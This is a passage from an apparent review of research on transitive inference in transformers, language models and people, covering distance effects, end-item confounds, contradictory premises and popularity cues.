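Geerts and colleagues also trained the network on linear regression problems, which involved no comparisons between items. Each sequence contained 12 examples of inputs x and outputs y = Wx, with a little noise and a new W, so the network had to infer the linear relationship from the prompt. When given the ordering problems with no further training, the network generalised to novel pairs, with a distance effect and an advantage for end items. It had no induction circuit, and the main axis of its internal representations, which accounted for about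 72% of the variance, separated the pairs by distance.

This agrees with the least-squares account of how training on neighbouring pairs places items along a line, except that the network seems to fit the premises in the prompt. So when a model fails on an order given in context, the cause may be its earlier training rather than a limit of its architecture.

### One network with both abilities

Russin and colleagues trained ten four-layer transformers both to chain comparisons and to store an order. Each pretraining sequence listed the neighbouring comparisons from one order, scrambled, and the network learned to write out reasoning steps before answering. Each of the 100 orders had its own cue, and the questions covered pairs one to six positions apart. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on one new order of seven items, asking only about neighbours and training only on the final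 answers.

The networks showed a distance effect when tested on the fine-tuned order with irrelevant premises in the prompt and no reasoning steps. On new items, with the relevant premises in the prompt and with reasoning steps, their accuracy fell with distance.

The networks saw only neighbouring pairs from the fine-tuned order, but they had been trained on distant pairs from 100 other orders. The distance effect is therefore weaker evidence about neighbours-only training than the result from the fixed order of seven images. The experiment does show that one network can produce both effects, each under the conditions the theory predicts. But because the researchers trained the networks to reason by a prescribed procedure, it doesn't show that a network would discover chaining by itself.

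The scoring also contributes to the reverse distance effect. Russin and colleagues averaged accuracy on new orders over limits of one to five reasoning steps, and a network can need more steps for a distant pair than the lower limits allow. A better measure is the smallest number of steps a network needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy, with up to eight steps available. This number rose with distance for new orders and stayed flat for the learned one.

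In another experiment, the researchers tested the two abilities against each other. They pretrained ten more networks with one order appearing in 20% of the sequences, then gave them premises that matched this order, reversed it or shuffled it. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the premises. When the networks answered immediately, their accuracy on non-neighbouring pairs was nearly perfect with matching premises, below chance with reversed ones, and near chance with shuffled ones.

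Neither copying nor chaining through the prompt can push a score below chance, so the below-chance score with reversed premises means the networks must have answered from something in their weights. The chance-level score with shuffled premises is consistent with this, since the stored order agreed with those premises on half of the questions. When the prompt held no relevant premises, the same networks showed an ordinary distance effect, which suggests they had stored the items in a line instead of a table of pairs. Reasoning steps moved the answers towards the premises, and distant pairs needed more steps.

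The two abilities also seem to compete during learning. Russin and colleagues fine-tuned networks that reasoned before answering, and in some of them switched off the two attention heads that contributed most to reading the premises. These networks later did better on novel pairs from the learned order and worse on new orders. The researchers compare this with a 2006 experiment by Frank and colleagues, in which people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning did better on novel pairs. With 11 people per group and p = .03, the human result is weak support for the comparison.

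### Skewed and diverse training

Russin and colleagues also varied how often each order appeared. They pretrained networks on 100 orders of the same items, and the probability of the mth most common order was proportional to m^(−s). Each order makes up 1% of the training at s = 0, while the most common order makes up 61% at s = 2, 92% at s = 4 and 99.9% at s = 10.

Networks trained on evenly spread orders did well on new orders given in context but poorly on the trained orders when the prompt held no relevant premises. As s rose, accuracy improved on the trained orders and fell on new ones. The networks did well on both between s = 2 and s = 4.

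The amount of training helps explain why the overlap is so wide. Each network saw 6.4 million sequences (100,000 steps of 64 sequences each). At s = 4 one order dominates, but nearly 490,000 sequences still come from the other 99 orders, and the network does better on those sequences if it uses the premises.

An even spread makes the orders both numerous and contradictory, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. They fine-tuned networks on one to ten orders, which either rearranged the same items or each used different items. Accuracy on the learned orders fell more steeply when the orders rearranged the same items, so contradictions between orders reduced accuracy more than the number of orders did.

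This gives a reason to expect a language model to behave differently depending on the attribute. Common objects have the same relative sizes throughout its training text, so storing those sizes is useful. People called Leo and Max appear in every order of height, so the model has to get their order from the prompt. However, the experiment manipulated only small networks, and it would be hard to vary a large model's training text in the same way.

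### Training sets that never require the direction

Some training sets let a network score well on questions about order without learning which of two items comes first. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained one-layer transformers to decide whether the second symbol in a pair follows from the first. They trained the networks on pairs up to a fixed distance apart and tested them on pairs further apart. The symbols formed several chains, and symbols in different chains were unrelated.

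With chains of 30 symbols, networks that answered directly became less accurate on the longer distances as the number of chains grew, with accuracy falling roughly as the inverse square of that number. Networks that first listed every symbol in the second symbol's chain stayed accurate. However, to handle chains twice as long, networks that listed the symbols had to be four times as wide, while those that answered directly had to be only twice as wide.

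These results show more about whether symbols are connected than about their order. Half of the examples were false, and most of those paired symbols from different chains, so a network that knows only which chain each symbol belongs to can answer nearly every question. Tong and colleagues left pairs in the wrong direction to future work. Listing the chain doesn't show the direction either, because the list includes symbols on both sides of the one in question.

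Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar problem with language models that were already trained in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*. They added new words to the vocabularies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the vector that represents each word. This is useful because the new words had no earlier uses that could reveal an order, and any ability to compare them must already be in the model.

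In the smallest training set, the models learned that word 1 is smaller than word 2, word 2 smaller than word 3, and so on up to word 10. On novel pairs, Llama scored 97% to 99% and Mistral 84% to 97%. But every statement in training and in this test was true. When the researchers reversed the neighbouring pairs, Llama was right 1% of the time and Mistral 3%. The models had learned to accept any statement they were asked about, including that word 2 is smaller than word 1. Shaki and colleagues therefore treat the high scores as inconclusive. The networks of Singh and of Geerts and colleagues could not succeed this way, because their training included each pair in both directions.

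A second training set added false statements to balance the answers. Accuracy now rose with distance, which Shaki and colleagues describe as a distance effect like the one in people. The end-item rule predicts a similar rise. The rule's score in the table is for a ten-item list, assuming that the model guesses on pairs without an end item.

| Distance | End-item rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
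| 2 | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% | 58% |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 65% | 58% |
| 6 | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 7 | 83% | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 9 | 100% | 90% | 94% |

Neither model beat the rule at any distance. A very noisy rank reader could produce similar numbers, so the table doesn't show that the models relied on end items. But the rise with distance isn't evidence of a line until someone scores the pairs without end items separately. The separate test of reversed pairs isn't evidence of a line either, because both models clearly succeeded only at distances 8 and 9, where every pair contains an end item.

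The test pairs may not have been entirely new either. Shaki and colleagues describe the added false statements as reversed pairs, with no limit on distance, so the training data may have included distant test pairs in reverse order.

The learned representations also hint at order. When the researchers averaged each word's representation over ten training runs, Llama's ten words lay along a curve in order, much as the model's own representations of the numbers 0 to 99 do. The average may reveal a weak tendency common to all the runs, but no single run showed the pattern, and the scores in the table come from individual runs.

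### One comparison that breaks the order

Real comparisons don't always form a single order. Cheng and Lippl give the example of Texas Hold'em poker, where one hand ranks above another if it is more likely to win when the two face each other. This relation is mostly transitive but contains loops.

They turned this into a test with nine items, numbered from the top. The training consists of the eight neighbouring pairs and one exception, in which item 6 beats item 4, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop. A sensible learner would still put items 1 to 3 in order and items 7 to 9 in order, and place all of the first group above the second. Cheng and Lippl checked the poker hands and found that these inferences would usually have been right.

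The least-squares problem that puts items on a line shows how the exception distorts the order. For a network with a conjunctivity factor of 0.15, adding the exception gives items 1 to 9 the ranks 1.15, 0.55, 0.15, −0.19, 0, 0.19, −0.15, −0.55 and −1.15. Inside the loop, the ranks rise from item 4 to item 6 when they should fall. The exception also lowers item 3 and raises item 7. Item 3 still beats item 7, but only by 0.30, while item 1 beats item 3 by 1.00, so a pair four positions apart is now harder than a pair two positions apart.

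If the conjunctivity factor exceeds one third, item 3 falls below item 7, and the network gets that novel pair wrong every time. On an ordinary list, networks of this type never make such an error unless they are fully conjunctive. Penalising large weights usually helps networks generalise, but here a stronger penalty lowers the threshold, so the error occurs at lower conjunctivity.

The ranks match the exception, since they place item 6 above item 4, but they conflict with the ordinary premises that 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6. The network can get those two premises right only by storing them as separate facts. If a strong penalty weakens these stored facts, the network should fail on the ordinary premises before it fails on the exception.

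Cheng and Lippl tested this on four small language models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5. They fine-tuned the models on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands would probably win. Some of the team names were invented, and in half of the poker runs they reversed the true order of the hands.

When the order had no exception, the models answered novel pairs well, though less accurately in the middle of the list. They did better with the true poker order than with the reversed one, so a pretrained model's existing knowledge affects its performance even on an order taught in the experiment. Fine-tuning all the weights, or only the final layer, generally worked better than LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

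With the exception included, the models mostly stayed above chance within the upper and lower groups. Results were much less consistent for pairs between the groups and for pairs inside the loop, where some models scored below 50%. When only the final layer of one Qwen model was trained and the penalty on changing its weights was gradually increased, accuracy on items 3 and 7 eventually dropped below chance, while accuracy on items 1 and 3 declined but never fell below it. The two ordinary premises in the loop failed much faster than the exception, as the theory predicts.

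Results for longer lists also matched the theory's predictions. The middle pair reverses at a conjunctivity factor of 0.33 when the groups on each side of the loop have three items, and at 0.17 when they have four. Lengthening the loop from three items to five lowers the factor only to 0.31. In the fine-tuned models, longer groups also reduced accuracy more than a longer loop did.

A language model's training text is bound to contain some comparisons that contradict the rest. One such comparison can reverse the model's answer on a pair outside the loop it creates, while the order within each group survives. A wrong answer on a single new pair is therefore weak evidence that the model holds no order.

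## Large pretrained models: how accuracy changes with distance

Researchers cannot withhold pairs from a large pretrained model, so they have looked mainly at how accuracy changes with distance. Accuracy should rise with distance if the model reads ranks and fall if it chains. Russin and colleagues found that most models did better on distant pairs when they knew the order from training, and worse when the order appeared only in the prompt. Two other studies found that accuracy rose with distance for orders given in context.

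### An early test on GPT-3

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They asked it which of two animals was bigger, with no premises in the prompt. They measured its confidence, the model's probability for the correct answer divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no". They could not use response time, psychologists' usual measure, because a language model's response time depends on the length of the prompt and not on its content.

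For seven animals from ant to whale, GPT-3's confidence rose with the distance between them in the order. It also rose for numbers, but GPT-3 was so sure about direct comparisons that the researchers had to make the questions harder. They set x and y equal to the two numbers and then asked which of x and y was greater. They found no distance effect for the first nine letters of the alphabet. For the first nine months the effect was reversed, and GPT-3 was more certain about two consecutive months than about two distant ones.

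The researchers concluded that the effect appears for comparisons of size and not for comparisons of order. The months may also be a special case because they form a cycle. September comes eight months after January, but January comes only four months after September, so the order of distant months is more ambiguous. The prompt contained no premises for GPT-3 to chain through, and strong memories of which month follows which would produce the same pattern.

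The animal result is less secure than its statistics suggest. Seven animals make only 21 pairs, but the researchers asked about each pair in 240 slightly different wordings and treated all 5,040 answers as separate observations. Distance 6 has only one pair, ant and whale, which are also the two end items.

### Familiar and new orders in 22 models

Russin and colleagues tested 22 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Ten were trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The other 12 do this only when the prompt asks for it.

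Every order had 11 items. The researchers asked only about the inner seven, at distances 1 to 6, because some models did better in context on pairs that included an item near either end of the list.

One test used familiar items and gave no premises. The items were countries, US states and cities ranked by population, animals ranked by body mass, and countries ranked by area. In the list of countries by population, the seven inner countries run from Singapore to Mexico.

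The other test used 11 common first names, with heights assigned at random. The researchers told the model that ">" meant "is taller" and listed the ten premises comparing neighbours in the height order. The premises were scrambled and written one per line, in the form "Bob > Mike". The researchers then asked whether a statement such as "Bob > Mary" was true or false. A second version used invented city names, such as Ostrelia and Morvath, ordered by population. Each pair was tested once with a true statement and once with a false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%.

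For direct answers, the researchers scored the model before it wrote anything. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At the point where the answer should begin, the researchers added the probabilities of "True" and "true", did the same for "False" and "false", and took the answer with the larger total as the model's.

This method gives an answer on every trial, even when the model is unlikely to say either word. If the total for "true" is 4% and the total for "false" is 3%, the method records "true". The size of the gap doesn't affect the result, so 4% against 3% counts the same as 90% against 1%.

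Accuracy rose with distance on familiar items and fell with distance on new ones, as expected, in 15 of 18 models. To measure this, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's accuracy at the six distances and averaged the slopes over the five attributes for familiar items and over the two versions for new items.

The other four models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-1.7B) scored no better than chance on the familiar items. This check used 378 questions per model, so a model needed about 206 correct answers (54.5%) to pass. Leaving these models out is reasonable for the familiar test, since a model that hasn't learned an order cannot show a distance effect on it. But the check doesn't cover the new items, so a model that scored at chance on all of those could still be among the 18, and its fitted line would slope downwards about half the time.

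Of the 22 models, 15 were less accurate on new items at distance 6 than at distance 1. If each model were equally likely to be more or less accurate at distance 6, 15 or more would be less accurate about 7% of the time. Several models come from the same families, such as Qwen3, so they are not fully independent tests. On familiar items, accuracy was higher at distance 6 than at distance 1 in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and attribute.

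The researchers also chose the familiar items to produce a clear distance effect. They first tested Qwen3-32B without premises, then spaced the items so that its accuracy would be near chance for neighbours and near ceiling for items six ranks apart. In three of the five lists, each item's value is about 1.6 times the value of the one below it, so items six ranks apart differ by a factor of about 18. No spacing would have produced this pattern if Qwen3-32B had no distance effect, but the steepness of its curve depends on the spacing they chose. The rise in the other models is better evidence, since the researchers didn't tune the items to them.

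The results at the largest distances come from few trials. With new items, each version of the test has 120 trials at distance 1 and only 20 at distance 6, because the inner seven ranks contain only one pair that far apart. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a score from 20 trials has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Each familiar list gives only two trials at distance 6.

### Whether a falling curve means chaining

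Accuracy can fall with distance without any chaining. A model that uses match-and-copy scores 100% at distance 1 and 50% at every larger distance, so a straight line fitted to its six scores falls by about seven points per rank. This model would therefore count as showing the reverse distance effect, even though it performs at chance on novel pairs.

Chaining predicts that accuracy keeps falling from distance 2 onwards, whereas match-and-copy predicts a single drop after distance 1. Every fitted line behind the count of 15 out of 18 includes distance 1, as does the comparison between distances 1 and 6, so neither result can distinguish the two explanations.

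Russin and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse effect in direct answers may seem surprising, since the model has to process every premise before it answers. They offer two possible explanations. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it answers. It may also be hard for a model to learn a method that handles distant pairs in a single pass. They found some evidence for this in their small transformers, which learned the task less well when very few training examples included written reasoning.

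### How much reasoning a distant pair needs

To see how much reasoning each distance required, the researchers limited how many tokens a model could write before answering, with limits from 0 to 1,024. Models trained to reason used their usual reasoning mode. For the others, the researchers added "Let's think step by step." to the question.

Each model wrote one chain of reasoning, always choosing the most probable next token, so it would have written the same opening whatever the token limit. The researchers could therefore test a smaller budget by cutting off the same chain after that many tokens. They then added "Therefore the answer is:" and compared the probabilities of true and false as before.

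As with the small transformers, the required budget at each distance was the smallest one that reached 90% of the model's best accuracy. This threshold means less when a model performs badly. If its best accuracy is 60%, it only has to reach 54%, which is four points above guessing. The researchers therefore gave no required budget when the best accuracy was not reliably above chance, which with 20 trials requires at least 15 correct answers.

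In 18 of 19 models, new items required more reasoning than familiar ones, and the amount required for new items rose with distance. The other three models had required budgets at fewer than three distances in both versions of the new-item test, so the researchers could not calculate a trend for them. The count of 18 excludes models that did not know the familiar orders, while the count of 19 excludes models that could not reliably solve enough of the new problems even with reasoning.

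Seventeen models had a required budget for new items at both the shortest distance (1) and the longest (6), and 15 of them needed more tokens at distance 6. For familiar items, by contrast, the required budget was smaller at distance 6 than at distance 1 in 61 of 75 combinations of model and attribute.

A rising budget is ambiguous in the same way as a falling accuracy curve, because a model that answered neighbouring pairs at once and needed 256 tokens for every other pair would also show a rise. The text of the reasoning is more informative. To answer a question at distance d, a model that chains premises has to combine them d − 1 times, for example by concluding from "Bob > Mike" and "Mike > Tom" that Bob is taller than Tom. The researchers counted these inferences in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After 512 tokens, both models had written at least 90% of the required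 inferences at every distance.

This is much stronger evidence of chaining than the curves, but it applies to written reasoning in two models. It doesn't show how a model answers without writing intermediate steps.

### The same test with people

Russin and colleagues gave a similar test to people online. They recruited 65 adults, and 40 remained after 13 did not finish, 11 failed the comprehension checks and one scored too low in training. The participants judged which of two everyday objects a group of aliens preferred. On-screen clues showed pairs of objects, with an arrow pointing to the preferred one.

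In the training stage, participants answered 100 questions about one fixed order of seven images. Each question compared two neighbouring images, and participants always received feedback. On 90 trials the clues were visible, so participants could work out the answer without remembering the order. On the other ten, where grey boxes covered the clues, accuracy rose from 53% to 86% during training, so participants learned the order.

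They then took two tests without feedback, in an order that varied between participants. In one, they compared the trained images while grey boxes hid the clues. In the other, they compared new images with all the relevant clues visible. As distance increased, accuracy rose for the trained images and fell for the new ones.

In the fitted statistical models, a typical participant's accuracy on the trained images rises from about 74% at distance 1 to 92% at distance 6. On new images it falls from about 94% to 70%.

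Response times show the difference even more clearly. For new images, participants took about 5 seconds on neighbouring pairs and about 15 seconds on the most distant pair, and response times rose with distance for 39 of the 40 people. For trained images, average times stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds and did not change significantly with distance. Accuracy was less consistent across individuals, and only 22 of the 40 showed both a rise for trained images and a fall for new ones.

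The researchers handled end items differently in the two halves of the experiment. For new images, as with the models, they added an extra image at each end of the list and never asked about it. For the trained order, they asked about all 21 pairs, including those with A and G, the first and last images. Participants did well on every pair containing G, but not on every pair containing A.

G appears in one of the six pairs at distance 1, one of the two at distance 5, and the only pair, AG, at distance 6. Part of the rise in accuracy for trained images may therefore come from participants remembering that G always loses. That memory doesn't explain the fall in accuracy for new images, so the human evidence for a reverse distance effect is stronger than the evidence for an ordinary one.

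The instructions may also have encouraged chaining, because participants saw a worked example of a transitive inference and practised combining several clues before the main task. People without this training might behave differently. Participants also had up to a minute to answer with the clues in front of them, so their situation was closer to that of a model that can reason in writing than to that of a model that has to answer at once.

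### Two reports of the opposite result

Russin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that gave language models the premises in the prompt and found the ordinary distance effect, with higher accuracy on distant pairs. The studies are by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, and by Wu and Deng (2025), in *Transitive Inference in Large Language Models and Prompting Intervention*. Russin and colleagues mention these results in a single sentence and do not test why their own differ.

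Rane and colleagues argue that language model testing should borrow methods from animal research, and they use transitive inference as their example. A review draft of *Position* describes chimpanzees that learned to pick the picture matching one they had just seen. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules instead of learning to match. The draft also describes pigeons that memorised individual answers with 24 images but switched to a general rule with up to 768, in an otherwise identical procedure. A language model's method might also change with the number of items, so a distance curve from one list length may not hold for others.

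End items are the most plausible explanation for the conflict. Suppose a model chains through the premises with 80% reliability at each step and guesses when a step fails. Suppose it also correctly answers 95% of pairs that include an end item, perhaps by remembering which items are at the ends. The table shows its accuracy on a seven-item list, calculated from these assumptions.

| Distance | Pairs without an end item | All pairs |
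|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 2 | 82% | 87% |
| 3 | 76% | 85% |
| 4 | 70% | 87% |
| 5 | no such pairs | 95% |
| 6 | no such pairs | 95% |

Without the end items, accuracy falls steadily with distance, as expected for a chainer. When they are included, accuracy rises from 85% at distance 3 to 95% at distance 5, and a straight line fitted to all six points slopes upwards by about one percentage point per rank. The same model would therefore show a reverse distance effect if the end items were excluded and an ordinary one if they were included.

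The size of this problem depends on list length. At distance 4, an end item appears in two of the three pairs from a seven-item list, two of the seven from an 11-item list, and two of the 16 from a 20-item list. Short lists are therefore the most likely to produce a misleading rise in accuracy when pairs with end items are included.

Russin and colleagues' curves don't show how the same models perform when the end items are included in the analysis or when the list is shorter, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

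Seven of the 22 models tested were no less accurate on new items at distance 6 than at distance 1, so a study of a few models could easily find no reverse effect. A model's earlier training can also produce a real distance effect in context, as Geerts and colleagues found in a small transformer they had trained only on linear regression problems. But nobody has shown that the training of any large language model has a similar effect.

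Reasoning could also change the curve, since the reverse effect in accuracy should shrink as the reasoning budget grows. The form of the reasoning matters too. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers to reason in four ways. With three of these, the models needed more steps for distant pairs than for close ones. With the fourth, they wrote down their conclusion so far at each step (first that A is above C, then that A is above D) and needed slightly fewer steps for distant pairs.

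Finally, studies differ in how they phrase the question and score the answer. Russin and colleagues tried 54 prompt formats and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy for direct answers on new items. They report distance curves only for that format, so another format might give different curves. They also scored only whether an answer was right, so a study that measured confidence, as Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge did with GPT-3, could find a different curve.

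## Same items, different order: separating the items from the attribute

A model that always picked the country it had read about most would often be right about which has the larger population, because people write more about large countries than small ones. Other familiar lists have the same problem, and distance curves cannot reveal it. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between popularity and population in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, using page views as a sign of popularity. In 68% of their pairs of countries, the more popular country also had more people.

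To detect such a model, a tester has to change one part of the test and keep the rest fixed. Which part to change depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Keep fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks items by the attribute in the question | Items | Attribute, to one that orders the items differently |
| The result doesn't depend on one lucky list | Attribute | Items |
| The answers follow the premises, or follow an order learned in weights | Items and attribute | Premises |
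| Common or short names don't produce the order | Attribute, name frequency and token length | Items |

When the order is given in context, random assignment controls for the names. Russin and colleagues gave Bob, Mary and the others new heights in every problem, so a model biased towards "Bob" would be wrong as often as right. Researchers can't randomly reassign values in familiar lists, such as countries ordered by population. Instead, Russin and colleagues left out countries and cities with few English Wikipedia page views, which removes names that a model may have barely learned. But Germany and Singapore are both on their population list, and Germany surely appears more often in training text, so frequency could still be a cue to the order.

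Token length matters most when the model answers by naming an item. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored such answers by comparing the probabilities of the first token at which two names differ. For the United States and the United Kingdom, these tokens are "States" and "Kingdom". If a model assigns a higher probability to one of these tokens for reasons unrelated to size, the score will reflect that too.

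### Four animals under two attributes

A horse, a giant tortoise, a cheetah and a macaw (a large parrot) typically weigh about 500, 200, 50 and 1 kg. Their order by lifespan is different. The tortoise can live over 100 years, the macaw about 50, the horse 25 to 30 and the cheetah about 12. Suppose a model has read most about horses, then cheetahs, then tortoises, then macaws, and always picks the more familiar animal.

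| Pair | Heavier | Longer-lived | The model's pick for both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, tortoise | Horse | Tortoise | Horse |
| Horse, cheetah | Horse | Horse | Horse |
| Horse, macaw | Horse | Macaw | Horse |
| Tortoise, cheetah | Tortoise | Tortoise | Cheetah |
| Tortoise, macaw | Tortoise | Tortoise | Tortoise |
| Cheetah, macaw | Cheetah | Macaw | Cheetah |

The model gets five of the six weight questions right, which looks like good knowledge of weights, but only two of the six lifespan questions. Weight and lifespan put three pairs in opposite orders: horse and tortoise, horse and macaw, and cheetah and macaw. A model with one fixed preference gives the same answer to both questions about such a pair, so it gets exactly one right and scores three out of six on these pairs, whichever animals it prefers.

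The pairs on which the attributes agree also help detect a model that holds a single order by weight and reads it backwards when the question is about lifespan. Such a model would answer all six questions correctly on the pairs where the attributes disagree, but only three of six on the pairs where they agree. A second attribute that exactly reverses the first is therefore a poor choice, because it leaves no pairs on which the two agree.

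A model that gets all 12 questions right must be using the attribute, though it could still have memorised the pairs. Four animals are also too few to rule out the end-item rule.

Russin and colleagues' familiar lists don't cross items with attributes in this way. Their lists of countries by population and by area share only the United States, which none of their questions include. They could have used one list for both attributes. From smallest to largest, the seven countries in their questions about area are Japan, Kenya, Tanzania, Mongolia, Algeria, India and Australia. Ranking them by population reverses the order of 13 of the 21 pairs. Japan, for example, has the least land but more people than any of the others except India. Asking about both attributes for every pair would give 42 questions. A model that always chose the same country from a pair could get at most 29 of them right (69%),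 and exactly half of those about the 13 reversed pairs.

They repeated the test with new items for the same attributes, using two more lists each for country population, state population and country area, and one more for animals. The new lists had the same spacing and no shared items. They guard against a lucky choice of countries but don't control for popularity, which would favour large countries on every list.

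### Premises that agree with the world, and premises that contradict it

To test whether answers follow the prompt or the weights, Russin and colleagues kept the items and the attribute and changed the premises. They gave their 22 models the five familiar lists again, this time with all ten neighbouring comparisons in the prompt. As with their small transformers, the premises were congruent, reversed or shuffled, and an answer was correct only if it followed from them. In the prompt, they also instructed the models to use only the comparisons given and no outside knowledge. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably answer that Germany has more people than Singapore even when the premises implied the opposite.

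When the models answered directly, they were more accurate with congruent premises than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and attribute. Twenty of the 110 combinations come from four models that scored at chance on these lists without premises. Reversed premises can't conflict with an order that a model hasn't learned, so some of the 29 exceptions are unsurprising.

Russin and colleagues also varied how well the models were likely to know the order by building 19 more lists, in which items six ranks apart differed in value by factors from 2 to 56. The better a model did on a list without premises, the worse it tended to do on the same list with reversed premises. A model with greater general ability should do better at both tasks, so this pattern is good evidence that knowledge in the weights interferes with the premises.

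This is weaker evidence that the knowledge is ordered by population or weight. A bias toward often-mentioned countries or a memory of individual pairs would also help with congruent premises and hurt with reversed ones.

In 98 of the 110 combinations, accuracy with reversed premises rose as the models' reasoning budget grew. But reasoning also helped on new names, which had no stored order, so some of the rise reflects better use of premises in general. A better measure of how far reasoning overcomes stored knowledge would be how fast the gap between congruent and reversed accuracy closes.

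For these conditions, Russin and colleagues cite Geerts and colleagues and *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025). ReCogLab is a program from Google DeepMind that generates reasoning problems from a configuration file and a random seed. Its comparison problems are about objects that differ in age, size or weight. Each object is a point in a graph, and each statement is an arrow between two points. The experimenter sets the number of objects, the wording and the order of the statements, and can therefore change the objects while keeping the rest of the problem the same.

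Liu and colleagues used ReCogLab to recreate cognitive science experiments, including some on congruence, with eight models ranging from the small Gemma-2B to GPT-4o. Russin and colleagues list the study among those that found content effects in language models, meaning that a model's reasoning depends on whether the statements fit its prior knowledge.

The design of ReCogLab limits what a content effect can show about attributes. Size and weight put most objects in nearly the same order, so a model with one fixed preference could do well on both. Only age gives a substantially different order. Liu and colleagues also chose the prompt for each experiment by comparing scores on 50 trial problems. A score of 80% on 50 problems has a standard error of almost six percentage points, so if two conditions end up with different prompts, part of the difference in their results may come from the prompts.

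### Why shuffled premises test chaining better than reversed ones

Russin and colleagues' theory predicts how accuracy changes with distance in each condition. The system is the limited-step chainer from their appendix, except that when its steps run out, it answers from its stored ranks instead of guessing. The table gives its accuracy under the earlier settings, with σ = 3 for the ranks.

The last three columns are for a system that never chains premises. On 70% of questions it reads the premises perfectly regardless of distance, and on the other 30% it answers from the same stored ranks.

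| Distance | Congruent, chaining | Reversed, chaining | Shuffled, chaining | Congruent, no chaining | Reversed, no chaining | Shuffled, no chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 78% | 85% | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 96% | 64% | 80% | 97% | 73% | 85% |
| 6 | 99% | 51% | 75% | 99% | 71% | 85% |

When the premises are reversed, accuracy falls with distance for both systems, because stored ranks more reliably give the wrong answer on distant pairs. A fall in this condition therefore does not prove chaining. When the premises are shuffled, stored ranks give the right answer half the time at every distance, and accuracy falls with distance only for the system that chains.

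This works only if the real order agrees with the premises on half of the questions at each distance. In the tests of language models, Russin and colleagues rearranged the items at random, ten times for each distance. At distance 6, each rearrangement supplies a single pair, so the split between agreement and conflict is like the result of ten coin flips, with a 34% chance of being 7 to 3 or more uneven. Every model also got the same ten rearrangements, so testing more models doesn't make the split more even.

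### People judging animals by weight

In their second human experiment, Russin and colleagues fixed the split exactly. Each question listed eight statements in scrambled order, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog." Participants had to say which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The researchers had sorted 33 animals into nine weight classes and took one animal from each class for every question, so the real order was always clear. They never asked about the two end items and never asked a participant about the same pair twice.

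One group of 49 people read only true statements. The other 50 people read eight statements based on a shuffled order, three to five of which were true. For this second group, the right answer agreed with the real order on exactly half of the questions at every distance.

Accuracy was lower in the shuffled group, especially on questions where the statements contradicted the real order. As distance increased, accuracy fell in this group but rose in the group with true statements. Response times rose with distance only in the shuffled group. Because the split was exact, stored knowledge of animal weights can't easily explain the fall in accuracy, so the fall is good evidence that people chained the statements.

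The rise in the other group is consistent with people comparing remembered weights, but it is weak evidence of how they used the statements, since they could have answered correctly while ignoring them.

Of the 132 people recruited, 14 did not finish, 12 of them in the shuffled group. The researchers excluded another 18 for answering at chance, 17 of them from the shuffled group. The people who remained in that group were probably better at the task than those who dropped out or were excluded, so the experiment may understate how hard shuffled statements are. The differences between the groups remained significant when the researchers included the people who had answered at chance.

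### Popularity, position and word associations

Models could also use cues other than popularity in place of knowledge of an attribute. Lehmann and colleagues tested ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on ten attributes, including the lengths of rivers, the heights of buildings and the atomic numbers of elements. For each pair of items, they used six wordings and both orders of the two names. In separate prompts, they asked for each item's value, such as a river's length in kilometres.

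If a model compares stored values, its choices should match the ranking implied by the figures it states, but often they didn't. The figures ranked the pairs more accurately than the models' direct choices did, so the models frequently got a comparison wrong even though they could state figures that implied the right answer.

The scoring somewhat favours the models' numerical answers. When a model gave several numbers in one reply, Lehmann and colleagues used the one closest to the truth. They also dropped the pairs for which a model gave no usable answer. For Llama-3-8B, this removed 11% of the pairs on average and as many as 48% for one attribute. Its numbers seemed to rank items better than those of much larger models, but the missing pairs may partly explain this.

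To separate the cues, the researchers labelled each question in four ways:

- whether the item with the higher value was also the more popular one
- whether the prompt named it first
- whether its name was closer in meaning to words such as "largest" than to words such as "smallest", according to a standard set of word vectors
- whether the model's own figures ranked the pair correctly

Lehmann and colleagues took equal numbers of questions from each of the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no labels, so each cue was right half the time and unrelated to the others. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference to accuracy.

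Position had the largest effect of the three surface cues in every model, and its ratio was almost 2 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. The ratio for the model's own figures grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models.

These ratios describe an unusual set of questions, chosen so that the model's own figures are wrong in half of them. The models' figures are seldom wrong for countries, so balancing kept only 77 to 288 of about 4,700 country questions per model. The results for countries are therefore much less certain than those for buildings or universities, where thousands of questions remained.

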